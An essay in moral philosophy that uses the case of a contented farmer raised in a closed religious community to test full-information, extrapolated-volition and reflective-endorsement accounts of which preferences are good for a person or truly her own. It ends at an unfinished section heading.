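# Reflective endorsement as a test of preferences: full information, the simple life and legitimate changes of mind

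## What it means to test a preference by full information

A preference passes the full-information test if the person would still hold it after learning everything that bears on her choice. Philosophers have often used the test to ask what is good for a person, or which of her wants are really her own, because what people want depends partly on what they know. The idea owes much to John Stuart Mill, who left the final judgment of which of two things is better to "competent judges", people acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls later developed versions of it. The test works well on people who have made a simple mistake, but it is much harder to apply to someone who is content with her life and has seen little of any other.

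Suppose Anna farms in a closed religious community where she has lived all her life. She works beside her family, prays with her neighbours and is content. She knows little of the outside world beyond the market town. This bothers a visitor who has grown fond of her, and who asks how she can really want the farm when she has nothing to compare it with. The visitor proposes to spend a year showing her cities, universities, other faiths and other kinds of work, and then to see whether she still chooses the farm.

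If Anna comes home after her year in the city and stays, we can be certain only that her preference outlasted this particular tour. That is weaker evidence than the visitor would probably take it to be. She may have come home because her mother is ill, or because she learned as a child to feel sick with guilt at the thought of leaving, and a year of museums would do little to lessen that guilt. She has also seen the city only as a guest, without the friends or the trade that make city life worth having for those who grew up there.

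If Anna leaves, the tour may have given her a new want, although the visitor believes it uncovered an old one. Her leaving therefore wouldn't prove that her contentment had rested on ignorance. If a city accountant spent a year on Anna's farm and never went back, few people would conclude that he had never truly wanted his old life, or that it had been bad for him all along. The same reasoning applies to Anna, unless something in her upbringing makes the two cases different. In that case the argument depends on her upbringing, which the visitor could have pointed to without any tour.

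Or she might wish that nobody had shown her, if she goes home, finds the talk narrow and the hymns thin, and cannot get her old contentment back. She now knows both lives, as the visitor wanted, and she judges that she was better off before. The visitor can hardly reject her judgment because it is unwelcome, but accepting it means admitting that the test destroyed what it was supposed to measure.

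### From the tour to full information

The philosophical version of the test doesn't require Anna to make the journey, because it concerns what she *would* want if she had full information. *Full information* means knowing all the facts relevant to a choice, usually including what each option would be like to live through. Imagining Anna with this knowledge is an *idealization*, which means imagining a person improved in some way, such as by knowing more or reasoning more clearly, and using the result to judge the actual person's preferences. The imagined Anna who has full information and reasons without error is her *informed self*.

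*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two everyday examples to show why this imaginary person matters. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed, so getting what she wants would do her no good. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although he would love it if he tried it, so his desires leave out something good for him. Anna's situation is more like the second, because she need not believe anything false about the city to be uninformed about it if she hasn't tried it.

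Sobel compares idealization to a careful tasting of ice cream. The tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, come to each one equally hungry, and try the flavours in different orders so that they get an accurate idea of what eating each would be like. The visitor's tour has no such controls. Anna might spend her first month with a lonely student in a rented room and her last at a music school, or the reverse, and reach different conclusions. This is *path dependence*, in which the outcome of reflection depends on the order in which facts, arguments or experiences arrive. It is hard to say what could clear away the effects of a year of someone's life the way water cleanses a palate.

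### Mistakes about means and changes of ends

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another. It is *instrumental* if she wants the option for what it leads to, as Anna wants rain for the barley, and *intrinsic* if she wants it for itself, as Anna may want the evening singing. Full information can affect both kinds, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

The standard example of the harmless effect comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Telling him that it is petrol does not meddle with his values. Williams adds that one can describe the man as wanting to drink what is in this bottle, a desire that depends on the false belief and should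 go when he learns the truth. One can also describe him as wanting to drink gin, in which case the desire survives and he only has to look for another bottle.

Anna's wish to stay can be described in the same two ways. Suppose she wants to stay because she believes that people outside are cruel and friendless. If she learns otherwise, her wish to live on this farm may fade while her wish for kindness and company stays the same, as in the petrol case. But suppose she wanted the farm for its own sake, for the work and the seasons, and after a year away she no longer does. She has not discovered that any of her beliefs were false, so anyone who calls this change a correction needs to argue that it is one.

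Many cases fall in between. Williams allows that a man may want something only because he has not imagined hard enough what it would be like. Imagining it more concretely can remove the desire, and imagination can also create new desires. The taste of pineapple is an example, and so would be much of what happened to Anna on her tour.

Her religion makes things harder still. Suppose she stays because she believes that God wants her there. If there is such a God, a fully informed Anna would know it and presumably stay. If there is none, she would know that too, and would lose her main reason for staying, as the gin drinker lost his for drinking. She could not learn which is true from a year of travel. A philosopher who imagines the informed Anna has to assume an answer, and that assumption may settle her case before the philosopher has considered anything about her.

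### Four questions the test is used to answer

People who propose the test usually have one of these in mind, and often slide from one to another:

1. What is good for Anna?
2. Which preferences are truly hers?
3. What must other people respect?
4. Which changes of her mind are legitimate?

The first question concerns her well-being. If we judge that by how many of her wants she satisfies, the answer depends on how we count. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* compares a rural gardener, who has few preferences and satisfies most of them, with an urban professional, who has many more and satisfies a smaller share. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the gardener satisfies 9 preferences out of 10 and the professional 60 out of 100. The gardener satisfies a larger share (90 per cent against 60), but the professional has a larger surplus of satisfied over frustrated preferences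 (20 against 8). Anna on the farm is something like the gardener, and the tour might turn her into the professional, which would be a gain on the second measure but a loss on the first.

The second question is about *authentic* preferences, which are a person's own rather than merely planted in her or imposed on her. Theories differ on what makes a preference authentic. An authentic preference can easily be bad for the person who has it. Anna may insist on working a steep field because her grandfather cleared it, knowing that the work is ruining her back. That preference is as much her own as any could be, but it is probably bad for her. Something might also be good for her without her wanting it. If she would love the cello but has never heard one, playing it might do her a great deal of good, even though she currently has no preference for it, authentic or otherwise.

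Whether a preference is really a person's own is a separate question from whether others must respect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible and independent person who can speak for herself, from an ideal of complete authenticity that few people or none may reach. Most adults have to count as autonomous in the basic sense, since this status protects them from people who would run their lives for their own good. The philosopher Uma Narayan sets a low standard for autonomous choice, partly to limit what the state may do to the chooser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports, she would count a choice as autonomous if the chooser is a normal adult without serious impairment and nobody has outright coerced her. So even if the elders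 raised Anna on threats of hellfire, and we doubt that her love of the farm is really hers, it doesn't follow that the visitor may put her in the car.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats children differently from adults. He imagines a society of many voluntary communities in which adults are free to stagnate if they wish. A central agency would protect their right to leave, but nobody would have to look at the alternatives. For children, however, someone must ensure that they are "informed of the range of alternatives in the world". Nozick recognizes that the home community may object, and leaves the problem open. His requirement for children is close to the visitor's proposal, except that Anna is an adult. If somebody owed her this knowledge at twelve and never gave it to her, it is not obvious that the obligation ended when she came of age. Offering her the tour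 might meet that obligation, but a compulsory tour would treat her as a child.

A *legitimate change* is a change of values brought about in an acceptable way, whatever the merits of the new values. Suppose the visitor forges a letter in which Anna's family disowns her. She leaves in grief, finds work in the city, comes to love it, and years later would not go back even after learning of the forgery. Her new life may well be good for her. Her new preferences may by now be her own, and other people certainly have to respect them. But the change was still illegitimate. If Anna says she is glad of the trick, she speaks from values that the trick produced. This is *self-ratification*, which means approving a process of change on the basis of values that the process created. A legitimate change can also turn out badly. Anna might read honest books, argue with honest friends, leave after long thought,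 and end up poor and lonely.

Forgery is an easy case. *Manipulation* is influence on beliefs, desires or choices that is objectionable because of how it works. Philosophers dispute its definition, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of their attempts, ends with the suspicion that there may be no definition to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), someone might manipulate people even with accurate information, by choosing what to present. Every tour involves such a choice, even one the visitor plans with the best intentions.

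### Judging by content and judging by history

Suppose Anna has a neighbour, Ruth, who grew up in a city, kept accounts for twenty years and joined the community at forty-five. Both women prefer the farm to the city. Someone who judges preferences by their *content*, meaning what the person wants, has to treat the two alike. If nobody could autonomously want a life of obedience and little schooling, then neither Ruth's preference nor Anna's is autonomous. Some theorists of autonomy argue that a preference for subservience is not autonomous, however the person came to have it.

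Someone who judges by *history* looks at how the preference arose, and there the two women differ. The usual worry is that a history like Anna's produces an *adaptive preference*, one formed in response to having few options. Jon Elster's classic example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them after all. Elster thinks this process is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Anna may not resemble him, since the fox wanted the grapes first and she may never have wanted the city. Martha Nussbaum's account fits her better, because it allows that lifelong habituation is enough to make a preference adaptive. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Some women who live under tight restrictions have not adapted in either way.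 Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and say openly that it limits their education and movement, but also value the standing it gives them.

The fox is also a problem for the full-information test. He knows enough about grapes but needs a ladder to reach them. Similarly, someone could describe the city to Anna perfectly, but if she had no money, no papers and no one to stay with, the same process might lead her, without her noticing, to find it unattractive. Telling a person about her options does not give them to her, though the visitor's tour does some of both.

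A preference can also be judged by *reflective endorsement*, rather than by its content or history. A person reflectively endorses a preference when she approves of it after thinking about it and about where it came from. If approval alone is the test, Anna and Ruth both pass, provided each has thought her choice over and stands by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a strict version in which self-government depends only on harmony between a person's motives and her own point of view, regardless of where that point of view came from or how well informed it is. On this version, the visitor doesn't need to take Anna anywhere to find out whether the preference is her own.

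### Four views of Anna's choice

Philosophers disagree about how much Anna's informed choice would settle, and most of their answers fall under one of four views. Defenders of the full-information view of well-being hold that what is good for Anna depends on what she would prefer if she were fully informed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* shows that this view still has advocates. Endorsement theorists hold that a preference is Anna's own if she stands behind it on reflection, though many add conditions on how she came to do so. Others argue that she could be content and at peace with her choice and still have a bad life, because it lacks things that a good human life needs. Sceptics about idealization deny that the preferences of an imagined Anna, however well informed, have authority over those of the actual Anna on the farm.

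## The view that informed preferences fix what is good for a person

Defenders of the full-information view hold that the farm is better for Anna than the city if, and because, she would prefer it once she knew both. On their view, her informed preference makes one life better for her than another, so there is no deeper fact about her good for her to get wrong. This is bolder than treating her preference as evidence of what is good for her. A doctor may treat a well-read patient's choice of treatment as evidence in this way, but she thinks that the right treatment would help him whatever he chose.

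In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton on the main reason for accepting this view. Railton holds that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless it would have some appeal for him, at least if he were "rational and aware". It is hard to believe that we could benefit Anna by giving her something that would never appeal to her, however well she understood it. Heathwood adds that the view can explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. If someone truly had no interest in friends, it would be at least as plausible that friends would do him no good as that they would.

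The view also appeals to people who want the state to stay out of arguments about how to live. Richard Arneson defended a version of it for this reason. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve quotes his description of the good as "an empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. An official who accepted Arneson's version would only have to work out what Anna would choose if she thought calmly, knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. He would not have to decide whether prayer is worth more than opera.

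### Mill's judges

The idea began as a defence of utilitarianism against critics who said that a philosophy with pleasure as its only goal was fit for pigs. Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) answers that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. For Mill, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is better in kind. Mill thought that such people clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even when it brings them more discontent. If a fool or a pig disagrees, he wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

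Mill's best argument for trusting these judges is that there is no better alternative. Only people who have felt both of two pains can tell us which is sharper, and he saw no reason to demand more when we compare two pleasures or two ways of living.

Mill gives little support for casting the visitor as Socrates and Anna as the fool. He counts the pleasures of feeling, imagination and moral sentiment among the higher ones, and Anna has plenty of those in her friendships and her evening hymns. The visitor, who has never farmed, also knows only one side of the question. Ruth, the former accountant, is the only person in the story who has lived both lives, and she chose the farm.

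Mill could answer that Ruth is no longer a competent judge. He noticed that many people start out loving noble things and later sink into idleness. He thought they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures, so they were not choosing the lower over the higher. He calls this ability "a very tender plant" that dies if nobody feeds it. That may well be true of some people. But if we conclude that Ruth has lost the ability simply because she chose the farm, then no judge's choice could ever count as evidence against Mill. He needs a separate way to tell when a judge has lost the ability, and he doesn't supply one.

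The same doubt applies to judges on the other side. Plato argued that the philosopher's life is the more pleasant because the philosopher has tried both intellectual and sensual pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones. Sidgwick (1907) calls this argument "palpably inadequate", since a philosopher may never have enjoyed sensual pleasure very much. Similarly, the visitor could spend ten years on Anna's farm without ever being able to enjoy it as she does.

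Another problem is that Mill's judges are other people, and where they disagree, he lets the majority decide. Suppose seven out of ten people who had lived both lives preferred the city. That might be good evidence about which life suits most people, but Anna could easily be like the other three. The philosophers who took up Mill's idea therefore asked what Anna herself would prefer if she knew what the judges know.

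### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and revises it to meet several objections. People want champagne that they know will disagree with them. Sidgwick explains that the bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so the drinker knows about them but is less moved by them than he will be when he feels them. People also sometimes get what they wanted and find it disappointing. And a prudent man learns to stop wanting what he can't have, such as great wealth or perfect health, without thinking it any less good.

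Each objection leads to a condition. Sidgwick suggests that a thing is good for someone to the degree that he would desire it if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. The first condition deals with the problem of the fox and his grapes, since what matters is what Anna would want if she believed the city was open to her.

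Something can be as pleasant as a man expected and still ruin him later, so Sidgwick goes on to ask what is good for someone *on the whole*. His answer is what the person would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, where every course open to him would lead. Sidgwick specifies present desires because some choices change what people want. A man can sink into habits that make him prefer his lesser good, and then live and die "a contented pig" without ever regretting it. We would not say that he had chosen well, so Sidgwick rejects the more obvious answer that a man's good is whatever he would choose if he foresaw all the consequences and never came to regret his choice.

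For Anna, this means foreseeing the whole of both lives before she decides whether to leave the farm. She would see that in the city she would slowly stop missing the hymns, and she would judge that loss with the feelings she has today. Sidgwick recognized that someone must have the authority to make this judgment, but philosophers dispute whether the Anna of today should have it over the Anna she might become.

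Sidgwick never fully accepted this definition. He called it intelligible and admissible, and saw the attraction of explaining a person's good entirely by facts about what he would want, without adding any command of reason. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's own good has authority over other desires, so he preferred to define that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. John Rawls later built on the version that Sidgwick had set aside. As Heathwood reports, Rawls took a person's good to depend on the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and accepted that if the man would choose this life after such reflection, then counting grass is good for him. On this view, no life is too simple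 to pass the test, and Anna's is much richer than the grass-counter's.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

A perfect forecast is easy to ask for, but Sidgwick doesn't explain how the facts are supposed to get a grip on a person's desires. Richard Brandt tried to fill this gap in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) with a procedure that he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. It needs no therapist. It goes roughly like this:

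1. Take something that the person wants, or dreads, for its own sake.
2. Collect the available information that bears on it. Brandt means what the science and public evidence of the day support, together with logic, so he asks for less than complete knowledge.
3. Have the person call this information to mind as vividly as possible, at a moment when it can affect the desire, and then do so again and again.
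4. Keep out everything else that might sway her, such as praise, threats, rewards and the prestige of the speaker.
5. See whether the desire is still there. If the process would extinguish it, Brandt calls it irrational. If it would survive, he calls it rational.

The repetition matters because of how Brandt thought people acquire desires. He drew on the psychology of conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike a thing because they associate it with something pleasant or painful. If a girl's parents scowl whenever she plays, she may grow up to dislike play, and hearing once that nobody will scowl at her now is unlikely to change that. She has to think many times of playing without being scowled at before the association weakens. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she would be terrified of dying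 from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far off to worry about. The procedure is meant to make what she already knows vivid enough to weaken her desire to start smoking. Sidgwick's champagne example raises the same problem.

Brandt expected four kinds of desire to do badly when tested against full information. The first depends on false beliefs. The second comes from parents, advertisers or the surrounding culture, and would never have arisen from experience of the thing desired. The third comes from generalizing from an untypical example, as Anna would if she dreaded all cities because one cousin had been robbed in one. The fourth is an adult's excessive desire for something they lacked as a child, such as money or affection.

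Anna's guilt at the thought of leaving is a good test of the procedure. She would picture herself on the train and, just as vividly, her mother well, the harvest in and the last person who left still getting letters from his family. If the guilt wore off after fifty evenings of this, Brandt would count her aversion to leaving as irrational to the extent that it came from the guilt.

But the guilt might never wear off. Brandt accepted that a desire which no information can shift is rational in his sense, because facts and logic have influenced it as much as they can. This is consistent, but it has a troubling result. The more thoroughly the elders trained Anna as a child, the more likely her guilt is to pass his test. The test would confirm a suspicion about her upbringing only if her teachers had been careless.

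The procedure can also destroy desires that had nothing wrong with them. Suppose Anna had to picture the wet movements of the vocal cords, accurately and in detail, every time she thought of singing, and after a month the thought of singing disgusted her. Most of us would sooner say that the exercise had spoiled singing for her than that singing had been doing her no good. Brandt can't easily dismiss such facts as irrelevant, since he counts a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants.

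Brandt used the procedure to say which desires are rational and what is good in general. But he preferred to measure how well off people are by their happiness, partly because their desires change so much over a lifetime. His procedure is still a standard model for those who define a person's good by her informed desires.

### Railton and the move from example to advice

Sidgwick and Brandt both use the informed self as an *example*. They imagine a fully informed Anna, ask what she would want for herself, and conclude that the same things would be good for the actual Anna. But the informed Anna already knows everything relevant, so she doesn't want a street map, a doctor's opinion, or a frank letter from someone who has moved to the city. Their view therefore implies that none of these would be good for the actual Anna, who needs them because she lacks that knowledge.

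The same fault arises whenever the knowledge itself changes what a person can enjoy. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who would not appreciate being given caviar today, although he might love it if his palate were properly educated. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self would like a hard problem to work on, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

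Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks the informed self for advice. Take a person A and imagine A+, the same person with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no errors of reasoning. We ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie will like the alternative. Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty himself, but he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he doesn't want them.

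Shemmer sets out the steps that lead to this position, and they are easy to follow with Anna in place of his "I":

| Version | The city is good for Anna if and only if... | Why philosophers moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Simple desire | she desires it | she may not know what it will do to her |
| Informed desire | she would desire it if she had full information about it and its effects | she may not understand the information or know the alternatives |
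| Informed self as example | she would desire it if she also understood the information, had experienced every life open to her and reasoned well about means | she would by then be a very different person |
| Informed self as adviser | her informed self, considering her situation, would want her to want it | it is unclear how the adviser should decide |

The last two versions can have opposite implications for Anna. If the informed Anna can follow every line of the string quartets, she would be bored on the farm within a week, so on the example version the city is better for Anna. On the adviser version, the informed Anna has to consider that the actual Anna can't read music, is good with animals and has friends who all live within two miles. She might advise her to stay, and perhaps to get a cello. She might also advise her to go, if she could see that Anna would learn fast and be glad of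 it.

The adviser might even want Anna never to take the tour. In one of the endings described earlier, Anna came home from the city unable to recover her old contentment. Her informed self would foresee this and could count it as a reason against the tour. Full information may therefore include the fact that Anna is better off without it. A visitor who accepted Railton's view would need a further argument to justify taking her to the city.

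Railton also wanted facts about a person's good to explain things that happen in the world. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) requires that such facts not depend on what we think about them, and that they be able to affect us and so shape what we think and do. Lonnie might try a lime soda for want of anything better, notice that he feels well, and after a few more trips find that he likes clear drinks and can't stand milk. His wants would have moved towards what was good for him without anybody explaining it. Anna has had a lifetime of this sort of feedback about farming, which is some reason to trust her liking for it. The visitor can't say that this experience has misled her, but he can reasonably worry that she has had no such feedback about the city.

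The advice version is weak because the informed adviser may not care about the person advised. Heathwood points out that Griffin's informed self might despise the man he used to be and think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Shemmer gives the example of a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We learn about the man's own goals from this wish, but very little about the neighbour's good. Likewise, if an adviser wanted leisure for herself and hard labour for Anna, this would show only that the adviser was unkind. We could require the adviser to be kind, and Arneson suggested one whose only aim is the good of the person advised. But then the theory reduces to the claim that what is good for Anna is what someone who wants her good would want for her, which is true but uninformative.

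Railton's wording partly answers this, because A+ has to consider what he would want if he found himself in A's place. That would make even a contemptuous adviser more careful out of self-interest, so we don't have to assume that he is kind. It does not settle which values he should use when he imagines the change. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too. The actual man seems entitled to refuse. Anna's informed self might instead have lost her faith, although nothing she learned refuted it. Shemmer would allow only advice that the adviser could in principle justify to Anna, at least through someone whom Anna has good reason to trust. That protects her from advisers who have gained or lost a faith in this way. But Shemmer thinks it also separates the theory from what we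 ordinarily mean by well-being, because the adviser's recommendations now depend on what she could explain to Anna, and the value of some things may be clear only to people who have lived with them.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account either has no authority for the actual person or becomes circular. I think the circularity comes from one particular repair, the kind adviser, which Railton didn't need to make. The question of authority is harder. Other critics deny that anyone could know so many possible lives at once, but the question would remain even if someone could.

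### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later proposed a closely related view called *extrapolated volition*. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring lemonade because you think your friend would want it if he knew what you know. You have extrapolated his volition by working out what he would decide with better information.

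Yudkowsky extrapolates a single person's preferences by asking what she would want if she knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and understood herself better, with somewhat more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. A man who campaigns against green shoes, and believes he does so out of goodness, might stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

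Arbital names Railton's ideal adviser among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's theory, but Yudkowsky's theory is about what is right, whereas Railton's adviser is concerned with what is good for one person. Yudkowsky also ties what is right to the person as she is at a given moment, so a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right. And he gives arguments a larger role than Brandt or Railton did. This matters for Anna, who might learn every fact about city life and still be moved by a new argument about duty to her parents. It also raises a new difficulty, because bad arguments can change people's minds too. Yudkowsky excludes those that amount to "hacking" the brain, and would draw the line by standards that the person herself would endorse. His related proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, concerns what a very advanced AI should aim at, but the individual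 version doesn't depend on it.

### Enoch's watch

All these philosophers base what is good for Anna on the preferences she would have if she were better informed, rather than on her actual preferences. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and then replies to it.

Enoch thinks that if preferences made things good, we would have no reason to correct them first. He compares them to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that her watch is clean and its battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on her watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. But if the reading on her watch determined the time, it would be noon whenever the hands pointed to noon, even with a flat battery, and she would have no reason to repair anything. Similarly, if Anna's preferences made things good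 for her, her preference for the farm should settle the matter. A philosopher who wants to inform her first seems to believe that there is a right answer and that she might miss it.

The same choice already arose in Mill. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Mill's judges. Either their preference makes a pleasure higher, or their experience enables them to recognize that it is already higher. If they recognize it, we can see why they need experience, but their preference doesn't make the pleasure better. If their preference does make it better, Enoch asks why their experience matters.

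Defenders might say that informed preferences give more believable results than uninformed ones. Enoch agrees, but thinks a theory needs more than this, because one could design many theories to give the same results. Defenders might also point out that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our wants more once we have. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ideas about value. That is a large exception, as Sobel notes, because Brandt and Railton both offered their accounts as revisions of this kind.

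Sobel's own answer is that Anna does have something to get right, but it is what the options are like rather than a fact about value. If she wants a thing under a false impression, her desire is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, which is not available. Once she is informed, her desire responds to the marriage as it would actually be. A subjectivist has good reason to care about that, since he thinks a thing is good for her because she wants *it*. Similarly, the careful ice cream taster needs to know how each flavour tastes, but there need be no prior fact about which one he ought to like.

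Sobel also denies that there is any special reason to start from a person's actual desires. Enoch had argued that there is, because subjectivists want a person's good to engage her as she actually is. Sobel replies that people in an unfamiliar town ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel that a good restaurant is alien to them because they hadn't heard of it. He says that if he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, that is enough to connect it with him.

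The idea that informed desires are more truly *for* their object answers Enoch's challenge when a desire rests on a mistake. If Anna dreads the city because she thinks everyone there is cruel, her dread is not really a response to the city, and a subjectivist can discount it without secretly assuming that cities are good. The idea is less convincing when she has no desire to correct. She has never heard a cello, for example, so she has no mistaken desire about it. Sobel lets desires count whether information sustains them or creates them, but this account of informed desires explains why we should discard a mistaken desire better than it explains why a desire Anna has never had should settle what is good for her now.

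His answer also covers only part of what philosophers in this tradition put into the informed self. It justifies giving Anna an accurate impression of each life, but it doesn't obviously justify giving her more self-control, or walking her through a thousand arguments, as Yudkowsky would. Sobel concedes that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide the perfect forecast. Enoch was not satisfied and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

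Some subjectivists prefer a theory without the informed self. Heathwood considers a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. A defender of informed desires would say that the pie isn't good for him because he wouldn't want it if he knew. Heathwood thinks we can say that eating it is good for him in itself, as it seems to be, but bad for him overall because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. This accounts for harmful mistakes and avoids Enoch's objection, but it handles Anna's case less well. If she stays on the farm and never wants a cello, none of her desires will be frustrated, so the theory can't explain how she has missed anything.

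The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes a position between Enoch and Sobel. He argues that critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the different purposes it can serve in a subjective theory. He thinks subjectivism at its core requires us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. Idealization could give a person new attitudes by giving her new knowledge and experience, or it could establish what she already values by clearing away confusion and contradiction among her existing attitudes. A subjectivist can defend the second kind against Enoch quite easily, because people misjudge what they value. Anna might say she cares most about the land, then realize after some thought that she would follow her family anywhere.

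However, this modest kind of correction does not cover cases like the pineapple and the cello, which were a large part of why philosophers turned to informed desires. It could show that Anna is muddled about why she loves the farm, but not that she would be better off in a city she has never seen.

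## The view that a preference is one's own if one stands behind it

Endorsement theorists think Anna can tell whether her preference for the farm is her own by considering whether she approves of having it. She doesn't need full information to do this. That is part of the view's appeal, because a fully informed Anna could be so unlike the actual one that it is hard to see why the informed Anna's tastes should decide which wants are the actual Anna's own.

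### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as Anna's desire to sing. People can have *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wishes he could feel their craving, because he thinks it would help him understand them. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't.

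Frankfurt cares most about a stronger kind of second-order desire, which he calls a *second-order volition*. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. To show why this matters, he compares addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it every time and loses. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. By taking sides he makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can sensibly call the craving that defeats him a force other than his own.

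Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But in Frankfurt's view he still takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Scanlon points out that this match is only a coincidence. Another addict never considers which of his desires he would like to be moved by. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, and counts all small children and animals as wantons.

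At least two desires keep Anna on the farm. She loves the work and the singing, and she wants to avoid the guilt she feels whenever she thinks of leaving. If she is glad to act on the first desire and wishes she were free of the second, then the love is her own, and the guilt is like the unwilling addict's craving. The visitor could find this out by talking to her in her kitchen. If she also approves of the guilt, because she thinks a daughter ought to feel that way, she is more like the willing addict. She might be unable to leave even if she tried, but her staying would still be her own doing.

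Frankfurt allows that someone may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and says that many people act as they would wish to without any struggle or forethought. Anna could therefore pass his test without much thought, which makes it easier to pass than reflective endorsement. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) said that love, like reason, both moves and constrains us. On that view, it doesn't count against Anna that she could never bring herself to abandon her mother, and this may be as good a sign as any of who she is.

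### Korsgaard's question

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the same ability to step back from a desire, but sets a stricter test. An animal acts on its impulses, whereas a person can notice an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The strength of the impulse doesn't settle that question. For Korsgaard, an impulse counts as a reason only if the person can, on reflection, adopt the principle behind it as a law for herself. The willing addict's delight in his addiction would not be enough to make his craving a reason to take the drug.

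In practice people draw their principles from what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Anna thinks of herself as a daughter, a farmer, a believer and a good neighbour. Suppose she has an impulse to leave in the middle of the harvest. She can see that if she did, she could hardly go on thinking of herself as a good neighbour, so she has a reason to stay until the barley is in.

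The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the same reasoning would work for a Mafioso. He lives by a code of strength and honour, and if the code requires him to kill someone, he may endorse that on reflection. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a kind of obligation, but thought he would give up the role if he reflected for long enough. On her account, anyone who acts for reasons has to value her own humanity, and consistency then requires her to value other people's. She also held that we should keep reflecting until we reach an answer that leaves no further questions.

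That last requirement could be hard for Anna to meet. If the elders taught her that a good daughter doesn't ask why, then she can't examine that identity as thoroughly as Korsgaard wants without already departing from it. She doesn't need facts about the city to examine it, but she does need to be able to pursue questions that her community may have taught her not to ask.

### Why a higher-order desire should count for more

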